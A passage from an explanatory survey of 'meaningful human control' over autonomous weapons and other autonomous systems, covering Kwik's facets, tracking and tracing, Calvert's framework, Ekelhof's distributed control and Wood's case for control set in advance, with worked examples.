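| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can override it or abort | If states agree, for purely defensive use against objects |
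| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for any weapon that states have not expressly exempted. This is the main difference from the ICRC's proposal, which permits autonomy outside its two bans, subject to strict limits. The default stops a state from exploiting a case that nobody foresaw. But even an uncontroversial defence system would need an international agreement, and states have found it hard to agree about these weapons.

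### Kwik's chain from awareness to accountability

By the early 2020s there were dozens of lists of this kind. Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, suspected that the lists described much the same thing and that their items depended on one another. His *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) built on Musco Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), which drew six key elements from definitions by states and organisations. Musco Eklund had also noticed that a commander who understands a weapon and its environment can better predict what the weapon will do, but did not pursue the connection.

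Kwik collected statements, reports and papers from 2013 to 2021 in which somebody claimed that a condition contributes to meaningful human control or is necessary for it. Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whether it came from a government or a single academic, and sorted them into Musco Eklund's six categories. Merging some categories and dividing others produced five "facets". Kwik also searched the texts for causal phrases such as "is a function of" and "can be achieved by", which showed how the facets depend on one another. The result follows the decisions of the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon, in this order:

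1. Awareness. The deployer understands the weapon (technical awareness), the place (contextual awareness) and how the weapon will respond to that place and to enemy countermeasures (interaction awareness).
2. Weaponeering. The deployer chooses the means for the desired effect, and can reject the autonomous weapon altogether.
3. Context control. The deployer restricts the weapon's targets, tasks and munitions (system control) and its area, time and surroundings (operational control). A live link for supervision and intervention is a further option (linked control).
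4. Predictability. The deployer can foresee the likely effects.
5. Accountability. Others can fairly hold the deployer responsible.

The deployer needs awareness to choose or restrict a weapon sensibly, and needs both awareness and context control to predict what it will do. Kwik therefore treats predictability as a result of the earlier steps rather than something the deployer can bring about directly. Accountability depends on all four elements, because awareness and predictability provide the knowledge that fair blame requires, and weaponeering and context control are the acts through which the deployer caused the harm. After the attack, the deployer assesses what happened and uses the findings to improve awareness for the next attack.

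This method shows which conditions people have proposed, but a popular condition may not be effective. Looking for common ground can also hide disagreements. One major disagreement remained visible. Some writers consider a live link essential, while others, including iPRAW, deny that the law strictly requires it. Kwik kept linked control in the framework and left the dispute open.

An invented case shows how the steps depend on one another. A commander wants to stop armoured vehicles from crossing a valley. Her munition recognises them by heat, size and tracks, and she has trained with it for months. But her map is two years old and doesn't show a new farm road along the valley floor.

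Her contextual awareness is therefore wrong, which also undermines her interaction awareness. She could have worked out that the sensor might mistake a tracked combine harvester for an armoured vehicle, but she has no reason to think about harvesters. At the weaponeering step, she prefers the autonomous munition to a missile that a soldier aims through a camera, because the valley seems empty. For context control, she sets a time limit of half an hour and a box of four square kilometres that includes the road. She predicts no harm to civilians, which follows from what she believes. The munition destroys a harvester and kills the driver.

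She reasoned well at every step after the first, so more training with the munition would not have helped. Whether she is accountable depends on why she did not know about the road. If last week's aerial photograph was in her unit's files, she failed to check what a reasonable commander would have checked. If nobody on her side could have known, she lacked the knowledge that fair blame requires. Kwik holds that accountability "follows naturally" once a deployer has properly carried out the earlier steps, but in the hardest cases one of those steps has failed without anyone noticing. Even a careless commander might escape conviction. Roff and Moyes report an argument that her fault would be recklessness at most, which international law has no framework for prosecuting in war.

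Kwik allows commanders to make up for poor awareness with tighter context control, but they can do this only if they know their awareness is poor. If the commander had known that her map was out of date, she could have cut the time to five minutes, shrunk the box or insisted on a live camera.

### Limits that other people can check

The main practical advantage of this approach is that a commander can write the limits into an order. For example, she might authorise a munition to attack only tracked armoured vehicles, between four given coordinates, from 5.10 to 5.25 a.m., with at most two strikes, after which it must destroy itself. A legal adviser can compare the order with the latest intelligence before launch. An engineer can confirm that the munition accepts the settings, and an investigator can later compare them with its log. By contrast, filling in one of NATO's blanks, such as "[sufficient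 time]", requires tests with people. The limits also hold when the radio link fails. Boulanin and colleagues add that their controls do not depend on a particular technology, so they can also apply to future weapons.

A planner can estimate how much a limit helps. Suppose that in each square kilometre of the valley, a civilian vehicle that the sensor would mistake for a target appears on average once every five hours. Over four square kilometres and half an hour, the expected number is 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the vehicles appear independently, the chance of at least one is about 33 per cent. With one square kilometre and a quarter of an hour, the expected number falls to 0.05 and the chance to about 5 per cent. A limit of one strike would cap the harm if a vehicle did appear. These estimates depend on the assumed rate of vehicles, which the commander with the old map would have put at zero.

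Her case also illustrates the main objection, which is that a lawful box on a map does not ensure that anyone is paying attention. An officer could copy yesterday's coordinates into today's order and sign it without further thought. Amoroso and Tamburrini call a weapon that can choose targets within preset limits "boxed autonomy" and generally consider it insufficient. One of their examples is Brimstone, a British missile that in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box". The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, or the missile would be wasted, but the missile picks which one to hit. An early version had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

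Defenders of limits reply that they never meant the box to be the only form of control. Boulanin and colleagues write that measures to control the environment do not relieve users of their duty to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use. Kwik puts awareness before any choice of weapon or area, and Horowitz and Scharre require conscious decisions. Live supervision does not guarantee attention either, since Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves note that people trust machines even more when their only job is to override them. A bored supervisor may also miss the harvester, but a small box still limits what the munition can reach.

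This answers the objection that the frameworks leave out attention, but it weakens the claim that outsiders can check everything that matters. An investigator can compare coordinates with a log in minutes, but cannot tell from the log whether the officer thought about who might be in the valley. Armies could require officers to record which maps and photographs they consulted, how old these were, how many civilians they expected and why they chose that box. An investigator could check those entries too, though an officer in a hurry could copy them from the previous day's order along with the coordinates.

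## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the old philosophical question of what makes people responsible for what they do, rather than from the operator or the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote it at Delft University of Technology, where much of the later work on their theory has also taken place. They meant the theory to cover cars and care robots as well as weapons.

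### Guidance control

The theory adapts an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control does not require freedom from cause and effect. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, people might lose responsibility whenever they handed a decision to a machine.

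Guidance control has two conditions, both about the process that leads to the action. The first is that the process must be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that in a wide enough range of situations it would detect strong reasons to act differently and lead the person to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may know that she ought to help an injured man in the street but be unable to go outside. She is excused because her phobia makes the process unresponsive.

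The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. Brainwashed people may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method and is responsible for the outcome.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so responsiveness to reasons becomes their tracking condition and ownership becomes their tracing condition.

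### Tracking and tracing

To satisfy the tracking condition, a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who argued in 1981 that people know something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a drone crew uses software to find out whether children are at a site. The software tracks this fact if it would report children whenever they were there and at no other time. Tracking also requires the drone's behaviour to change when the children's presence removes the crew's reason to attack.

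A system can give the right answers while tracking the wrong feature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Suppose a test contains 50 wolves, 48 of them in snow, and 50 huskies, two of them in snow. A rule that labels every snowy picture "wolf" and every other picture "husky" gets 96 of the 100 right, but it would mislabel every husky if all 50 were in snow.

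No real system responds correctly every time, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still satisfy the tracking condition if it has a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

Tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. At the moment of the crash, the driver may be incapable of responding to anything, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. With complex machines, responsibility often traces back to other people. If a collision-avoidance system leaves a pilot no way to prevent a crash, he may be at fault for not checking the system before take-off, or the fault may lie with an engineer or inspector whose work he had to rely on.

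Tracing therefore requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The group has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no single person does, so tracing fails. The requirement is partly meant to prevent harm, since a person who has both is able and motivated to stop it.

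A system can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose a town runs a driverless shuttle past a school. The transport manager knows that its sensors miss small children at dusk and that parents would rightly blame her for an accident, but she runs the evening service anyway. Her knowledge satisfies the tracing condition, but the shuttle fails the tracking condition because she wants it to stop for children, and at dusk it would drive on whether or not a child was there.

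The town then buys better sensors, and the shuttle responds to children, ambulances and roadworks as everyone wants. The manager retires, and her successor accepts responsibility for the service but doesn't know that the shuttle depends on a monthly map update. The manufacturer's engineers know this but think running the shuttle is the town's concern. The shuttle now meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, so it might go for years without an accident and still not be under meaningful human control.

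A system that satisfies both conditions can still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. Because the weapon does what she wants and she knows what she is doing, it is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty of the attack.

### Why presence at the switch does not settle the matter

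*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that the theory bases control mainly on how well a system's behaviour matches and varies with its controllers' reasons, rather than on a direct causal link. A controller therefore need not be close to the machine or act at the last moment. The shuttle could run with nobody on board or watching and still be under human control, provided that its behaviour changed when the relevant reasons changed and someone understood it and accepted responsibility for it.

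Conversely, a system can lack meaningful human control even when a person is at the controls. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a test driver present. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that naming the driver as the responsible person would not have been enough to satisfy the tracing condition. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a car designed so that a person could realistically act on that responsibility.

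The same reasoning led Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven to deny that a person must always decide on an autonomous weapon's attack shortly before it happens. They also doubted that existing military procedures were enough, because requiring a commander to understand a weapon does not ensure that the commander does. In 2018 they concluded that a robot attacking without supervision on an unpredictable battlefield would fail the tracking condition, since it could not follow the legal reasoning or distinguish civilians who seemed to be taking part in armed resistance from other civilians. They left open whether future weapons could meet the condition in suitable operations.

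### Putting reasons in order

A car has to respond to many reasons, which often conflict. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges them on a scale by how closely they influence the car's behaviour. Proximal reasons are close to the action, such as a driver's intention to brake or change lanes now. Distal reasons are further from it, such as the driver's plan to get home in time for a football match and, further still, society's traffic laws and safety norms.

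As Kozlovski reports, they illustrated the scale with two simple rules:

1. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, the car responds to the most proximal.

In their example, Lucy is on her way home in a self-driving car and wants to drive it herself. No more distal reason conflicts with her intention, so the car hands over control. A few minutes later, its sensors detect that there is an obstruction ahead and that she isn't slowing down. Her intention to drive now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, and the car takes control back. On this account, the car is still under human control because it is responding to reasons that Lucy and other road users share, even though Lucy has lost control on a scale that only measures who is steering.

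Ordering reasons from proximal to distal does not rank them by importance. Suppose Lucy swerves across a solid white line to avoid a child. Her intention is proximal and the traffic rule is distal, so a car that considered only these two would stop her. But protecting the child is also a distal reason, and it conflicts with the traffic rule, so somebody has to rank the two before the rules can determine what the car should do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the choice of reasons open as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

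### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could build. The 13 authors, from fields including engineering, philosophy and design, brainstormed solutions and grouped them into four properties. They applied these to a driverless car that a person must supervise and to software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews on facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The table summarises what each property requires of a designer.

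| Property | What the designer has to produce | Car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral operating domain | A description of where the system can work and what it ought to do there, with built-in limits | Weighs safety, travel time and older people's independence | Weighs less discrimination against applicants' say in how they present themselves |
| Compatible representations | A list of what people and software each need to represent, with displays, training and tested models of human behaviour | Driver and software agree on who is steering | Employer, applicants and software use "teamwork" in the same sense |
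| Ability and authority to match responsibility | A division of roles that gives people the skill, time and means to act | The alarm sounds early enough for the driver to respond | The manager assesses candidates instead of just signing off scores |
| Links from the system's actions to human decisions | Records of important decisions and explanations of what the system did | After stopping at a crash, the car reminds the driver of the duty to help | Explanations connect each score to the skills the job requires |

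The operating domain extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which automated driving should work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary. For example, a person can use a hammer to hit someone, but ought to use it for nails. Some boundaries are fairly easy to build in, such as a digital fence that keeps a drone out of an area. Moral boundaries are harder because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them, so people must remain able to decide when the system should depart from them.

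The third property requires that a person's responsibility not exceed their authority, and that their authority not exceed their ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this structure from earlier work by Flemisch and others. The employer in the hiring example fails the second part, because they have the authority to set the pass mark but little ability to judge what a pass means, since nobody explains how the software calculates the scores.

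The links in the fourth property must work in both directions. People making a decision should know at the time that they are responsible for what the system does as a result. After an accident, an investigator should be able to work back from the system's action to the decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which requires a person who understands but not a record that others can inspect.

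They consider all four properties necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. A system that has all four may still fall short, because each property is a matter of degree and they set no general threshold for how much is enough. A design team can therefore use the properties as a list of what to produce, but not to determine whether it has done enough.

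### Calvert's principles and framework

By the 2020s researchers had applied the theory in so many ways that the versions were drifting apart. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, sought a common version for any autonomous system. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared related concepts such as certification, and derived nine principles. Tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal are three of them. The others call for:

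- looking at the whole system, including how its parts interact
- using the theory both to design systems and to evaluate them in service
- updating the system and its users as experience accumulates
- involving a broad range of the people affected
- making clear what the person and the machine each do
- building in backups, which the earlier theory had not included

The framework places people and organisations on three levels. In the town's case, the shuttle, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. The next level includes the manufacturer, the people who train users, and the street with its other traffic. The outermost level includes government, regulators and the public. After a near miss, the user may learn from it, which Calvert calls proximal updating. The manufacturer may change the software or a regulator may change the rules, which is distal updating. Calvert criticises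 Kwik's weapons framework for concentrating on the operator and leaving out these other people.

To apply the framework, a team first lists the parts of the system and classifies each as proximal or distal. It then examines who can control the machine directly and who can influence it from further away. Next, it examines how the chain of control runs and whether each person in it has the necessary knowledge. Finally, it examines how the machine responds to human reasons. Calvert admits that this responsiveness, called tracking, is harder to capture than tracing. The team has to define and validate the human reasons separately for each system.

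Updating a system can also improve tracking while weakening tracing. A shuttle that learns from each trip may respond better to children while its manager's understanding of it becomes outdated, unless her training keeps up with the changes.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant. It does not determine whose reasons should prevail when, for example, a passenger wants to get home before kick-off, the car's designer wants to avoid lawsuits by having it stop for anything doubtful, and a cyclist wants more room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which reasons are relevant means choosing norms. For cars, they suggest following all official traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not each driver's personal interpretation of them. That would rule out speeding to get home for the match,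 but it would not settle how cautious the car should be.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems should track normative reasons, those that actually count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates someone. This explains why a car should refuse when its user wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But Kozlovski describes a gambling addict who tells the car to drive to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, yet many people would object if the car refused. Designers could exclude the choice of destination from the reasons the car responds to, but they would still be deciding whose judgement should prevail.

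Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory relies on a disputed position in moral philosophy. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that the same basic reasons apply to everyone. If they are right, a system that tracks those reasons is not tracking any particular person's reasons, and it is hard to see how tracking could help identify who is responsible. Supporters who want tracking to do this therefore have to accept that some reasons belong to particular people, such as a parent's reason to care for her own child.

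Even full agreement on the reasons may not produce a single answer. Kozlovski discusses software that recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons would equally have allowed giving it to patient B, although the two options are not exactly equal in value. Designers could give every reason a number and add up the numbers, but the precision would be artificial. A doctor who had to justify the choice would need to know which trade-offs the designers had built in, and "patient A is younger" would not be enough if other factors favoured B. The software could flag such cases and leave them to a person, but this would limit its usefulness if such cases are common.

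Bystanders are in the weakest position. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that a system can be under meaningful human control with respect to some people and still produce results that society finds unacceptable. A claim that a car is "under control" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies whose reasons the car tracks, and bystanders such as cyclists can reasonably ask who chose those people.

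### How anyone could observe tracking

Tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons were different, so a record of good behaviour cannot establish it. Testers can gather better evidence by changing one thing at a time. For the shuttle, they could build pairs of simulated scenes that differ in a single feature. Its behaviour should change when that feature matters, such as whether a child or an empty carrier bag is in the road, and stay the same when it is irrelevant, such as the colour of the child's coat. Such a test would have exposed the flaw in the snow-detecting classifier, which could score 96 per cent on ordinary pictures.

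The tests have to include the surroundings and the staff as well as the vehicle, because a fenced lane or an alert supervisor may supply the responsiveness that the software lacks. They also cover only the reasons the testers thought to include. If the testers forget that drivers should make way for funeral processions, no pair of scenes will reveal that the shuttle cuts through one. Good results would therefore support the claim that the shuttle tracks the listed reasons under the tested conditions, but not that it tracks all the relevant ones.

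Tracing is easier to check. An examiner can ask the manager what the shuttle does in fog and who would answer for an accident. Calvert describes earlier work in which he and others scored how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car could exert. These scores still depend on the scorers' judgement of what each person needs to know.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood argues that tracking is too strict a requirement. Suppose an office worker sets a thermostat to 72°F (22°C). The thermostat adjusts the heating without further instructions, but the worker still controls the temperature because the thermostat carries out his wishes. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives the worker a moral reason to make the room warmer that the thermostat cannot detect.

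Wood makes the thermostat "smart" to answer the objection that it is too simple to count as autonomous. It senses how warm the worker feels and learns to keep him comfortable. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. Perhaps he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that morning he forgot about the visit. Wood holds that the thermostat is still under meaningful human control, and that the worker had control but failed in his duty to his colleague.

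Wood makes the same point about a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where each bullet lands but does control the gun, and uses it with criminal negligence. Wood adds that if unpredictable effects were enough to remove control, wind would remove it too. International law also does not require weapons to track reasons, since weapons do not make decisions. Wood still thinks that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven provide a solid philosophical basis for the concept.

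Defenders can reply that tracking applies to the worker and the thermostat together. Kozlovski stresses that the "system" in this theory includes the people and institutions around a device. Fischer and Ravizza's condition also allows for lapses, because it depends on how a process would respond across a range of situations. The worker would have set the room warmer if he had remembered, just as he would on most other mornings. He and the thermostat therefore form a responsive system that failed once. Defenders can keep the tracking condition and agree with Wood that the worker is to blame for forgetting.

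The gun is a harder case for Wood because people who demand control over weapons care about what the bullets hit, and Wood concedes that the shooter does not control that. Controlling the gun is enough to make the shooter guilty, but it does not protect the people below.

However, if a forgetful user and a simple device can satisfy tracking together, then so can a competent user with almost any tool, and the condition excludes much less than it first seemed to. It still excludes some cases. If the worker learns of the visit only at noon, when he can no longer change the setting, he knows the reason to change it, but neither he nor the thermostat can respond to that reason. A defender of tracking should conclude that he has lost control of the temperature for the afternoon, at least as far as his colleague's health is concerned. On Wood's view, he exercised control that morning, when he chose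 the setting and chose to rely on a device that he could not adjust later. Wood gives a similar defense of using weapons that no one can recall.

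## Control exercised in advance and across an organisation

Wood's office worker exercised all his control in the morning, by setting the thermostat, and let it run in the afternoon. Armed forces also make most decisions about an attack in advance, but they divide those decisions among many people. By the time a pilot drops a bomb, others have usually chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and picked the weapon. Several writers therefore argue that looking only at the last operator misses most of the control that people exercise.

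### Who decides what in an air strike

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) complains that debates about human control tend to ignore how armed forces choose and attack targets. Her research included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners and time at military exercises and war games. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an earlier version of the argument on the ICRC's blog, describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

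Staff at headquarters approve the target before take-off. They give the pilot a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of collateral damage, a recommended mix of weapons and the weather forecast. The flight then follows six standard steps.

| Step | What the pilot does | Who or what settles the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to where the bomb can reach the target | Planners supplied the coordinates |
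| Fix | Trusts the aircraft's systems, because cloud hides the compound | Headquarters identified and validated the target |
| Track | Almost nothing, because a compound cannot move | The earlier identification still stands |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the bomb's course, angle and speed | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have considered the law and the risk to civilians |
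| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer suggests the moment, and the bomb steers itself |
| Assess | Reports what little is visible | Other people collect more information |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. When the risk to civilians is low, commanders often let the pilot strike without asking again. People could disagree about whether this is meaningful control, since the pilot presses a switch when a computer suggests it but also expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks they should instead ask how the whole military organisation keeps control over the important decisions, and she calls what she found "distributed control". Staff often approve a target before anyone has thought about which weapon to use, so a definition that covers only the operator and the weapon leaves out the decision about what to attack.

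Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* makes the same point with an imagined strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants. In the scenario, the public argues about the operator and overlooks both the designers and the planner who brought the weapon into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places.

Ekelhof's case shows that armed forces spread decisions out, but not that they do it well. It is also an easy case, because planners had time to study the target, a building. On missions against targets that appear unexpectedly, a pilot may take off with only the coordinates of an area to patrol and later attack without knowing what type of target it is. Ekelhof accepts that such missions need other forms of control.

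Applying her argument to autonomous weapons raises a bigger difficulty. Somebody at headquarters judged the compound, even though the pilot did not. But if a munition picks its own target from a general profile, perhaps nobody in the organisation has ever considered the particular truck it hits. Human control allows a judgement to be spread across several people, but somebody still has to make it.

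### Points of control across a weapon's life

The British government's expert paper *The human role in autonomous warfare* extended the discussion of human control beyond the attack itself. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the paper under 18 November 2020. Its diagram shows "touchpoints", points in a weapon's life where people can exercise control or make it possible for others. Boardman and McNeish, who say colleagues call it the "sunrise" diagram, describe three layers. The inner layer divides the weapon's life, including the targeting process, into six stages. The middle layer gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer layer adds wider influences such as regulation and standards.

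The diagram shows how many people besides the operator affect what a weapon does. An engineer who leaves the software's uncertainty off the screen limits what every later operator can notice. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* sorts the people involved into developers, commanders and operators, and concludes that operators in some ways have the least control. They may be tired or overloaded, and the weapon may act faster than they can.

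But a map of touchpoints does not show how much each one matters. A weapon could have dozens of touchpoints during development and hardly any in battle. Two days after the date of the British paper, Moyes and other campaigners raised this worry in Article 36's *Letter to the UK government*. They agreed that control matters throughout a weapon's life, but feared that the British view overemphasised research and development. They wanted control over "actual, specific battlefield decisions", with duties to limit where and for how long a system operates and to specify its targets. In its reply, the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) repeated that British weapons would always be under human control and defended studying the whole life cycle.

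According to Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), people still understand the term "life cycle" in different ways, and the differences affect whom they hold responsible. A university laboratory, for example, may share responsibility if the cycle starts with research, but not if it starts when an army signs a contract.

### Three layers and three periods

Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arranged control in a grid. Its rows are the technical layer (the machine), the socio-technical layer (people working with the machine) and the governance layer (the institutions that supervise them). Its columns are the periods before, during and after use. Most of the examples below come from Boardman and McNeish, who filled in the grid for military AI in general.

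| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Lawyers review whether the weapon is legal | Commanders follow rules of engagement and take legal advice | Officials evaluate whether the policy worked |
| Socio-technical | Instructors train the operators | Units record who is responsible for the system's effects | Investigators analyse serious incidents |
| Technical | Engineers test the system and check its training data | Engineers set limits for the mission and retest retrained software | Engineers use the data collected to improve the next version |

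The cells depend on one another. Suppose engineers build a munition that keeps no record of why it selected a target. After a bad strike, technicians have nothing to examine, the operator cannot explain what happened, and investigators cannot tell a faulty sensor from a careless order.

Verdiesen and colleagues designed the grid to find such gaps, and they found one in the governance layer during a weapon's use. Institutions supervise a weapon before it enters service and review its use afterwards, but the researchers found no process in the literature for institutional oversight while it operates. A later review may therefore have no independent evidence of what people did at the time. Boardman and McNeish have entries for this cell, including doctrine and legal advice to commanders, but these all guide the people running the mission, and none provides for an outside body to monitor it.

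### Wood's case for control in advance

Nobody can guide or stop an off-the-loop weapon once it is released. Wood argues that people can still meaningfully control it through the limits they set beforehand.

Some limits are physical. A weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits restrict when and where a weapon is used. For example, the user of an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish tanks from heavy farm machinery can choose to release it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user can also set the targeting parameters, such as by requiring radar, sound and ground vibration all to match before the weapon fires, or by loading a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike.

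Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people need to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" when it carries out what its user has decided. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and releases a weapon to do it. Each vehicle is hit because the soldier wanted it hit. If the soldier knew that the weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and it does, the soldier still had control and is responsible for having taken the risk. Wood compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The user has to understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and limit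 it accordingly, so Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

A "will-offloading" system is one that people let decide for them. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets but cannot fire, and a person approves every strike. But that person sees the recommendation before forming a view, and may come to trust the software more than their own judgement. In Wood's view, someone who simply defers to the software no longer controls anything. An officer who approves every strike can therefore have less control than a soldier who releases a weapon that no one can recall.

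Wood considers the objection that senior officers also set parameters for recommendation software. He replies that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement before releasing it, whereas an analyst gets involved only after the software has produced an answer. But the weapon's user may skip that thinking. A soldier who copies the map square from a program's list of suggestions has handed over the decision just as the analyst did, and the weapon will still carry it out. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether recommendation software helps or replaces its user. His distinction is therefore more useful for classifying how machines are used than for classifying the machines themselves.

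### The case for judging each attack

Wood's opponents hold that a person has to judge each attack, and that limits set in advance are no substitute for this. They rely on the principle that the law is addressed to people. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) reports that delegates at the UN talks broadly agree on that principle. A commander who approves a general type of target for a whole district has not judged who is near any particular strike or what it would achieve. Human Rights Watch (2021) wanted a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

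Wood argues that some versions of this demand look like conditions for using off-the-loop weapons but in effect ban them. If control means directing each attack as it happens, no off-the-loop weapon can qualify. The condition would also rule out missile defences that few people object to. It might even rule out older munitions that split into several warheads, because the user cannot foresee exactly what each warhead will meet.

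The word "disguise" is not quite fair. Article 36 (2013) openly presented its call for a ban as part of a wider argument for a legal duty to control individual attacks. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016, in a passage Wood quotes, that "only a ban" could effectively guarantee such control. Wood acknowledges this open campaigning but maintains that the groups also put forward moderate-sounding principles that amount to the same ban.

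How well the charge fits depends on what counts as an attack. Wood objects that in law an attack can be a larger operation with many strikes. Article 36 also allows several shots within limits of space and time, and its 2013 requirements do not include having a person watch until impact. A missile that nobody can recall might meet these conditions if it searched a small area for a minute. The charge fits Human Rights Watch better, because the group wants humans to control the selection and engagement of targets.

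The two sides also want some of the same measures. The campaigners' 2020 letter called for control over location, duration and targets, which are the limits Wood relies on. The two sides disagree about how much a single judgement can cover before it goes out of date.

### How fast the situation changes

This is partly a factual question, which neither side can settle by defining control. Suppose an event that would change a commander's mind, such as the arrival of a bus full of civilians, happens in the target area once every ten hours on average. If these events are random, the chance of at least one is about 1.7 per cent in ten minutes, 9.5 per cent in an hour and 59 per cent in nine hours.

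If a supervisor notices half of these events and stops the weapon in time, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed over nine hours is still about 36 per cent, nearly four times the risk of a one-hour mission with no supervisor. Short time limits can therefore protect civilians better than mediocre supervision. But if the mission has to last nine hours, the supervisor removes a large part of the risk.

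Wood has to show, for each use, that the judgement made before launch will stay sound until the last moment the weapon could strike. That requires evidence about the area, such as how often traffic passes and when people go to work. He agrees that precautions must grow with the time and distance between release and impact. His comparison with a bullet and Horowitz and Scharre's with a thrown rock are of little help here, because bullets and rocks land within seconds.

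Anyone who wants a person to judge each attack as it happens has to show that this person would notice a change in circumstances and could act on it. ICRC (2019) notes that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, time and a means of intervening. A fast missile can leave too little time to intervene, and a jammed radio can make intervening impossible. In such cases, tighter limits set in advance would do more good than requiring a person to judge each attack live.

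The calculation above assumes that events arrive at a steady rate, but an attack itself changes the situation. After the first explosion, drivers flee, crews surrender and ambulances arrive. A count of traffic on a quiet day would badly underestimate this activity, and a shorter time limit may not help if it all happens within minutes. A limit of one strike, after which a person has to decide again, addresses the problem more directly. This supports Article 36's demand for a new human judgement before each attack.

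Ekelhof's example of an air strike partly supports both sides. Headquarters may have approved the compound well before the flight, so armed forces already act on judgements that are hours or days old. But headquarters can still call the aircraft back until the pilot presses the switch.

### When many people share control

Suppose the strike kills displaced families who moved into the compound two days earlier. The analyst had correctly described the compound from the previous week's photographs, the legal adviser assessed that description, the commander relied on the analyst and the adviser, and the pilot saw only cloud. Each of them did a reasonable job. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems answerable for it.

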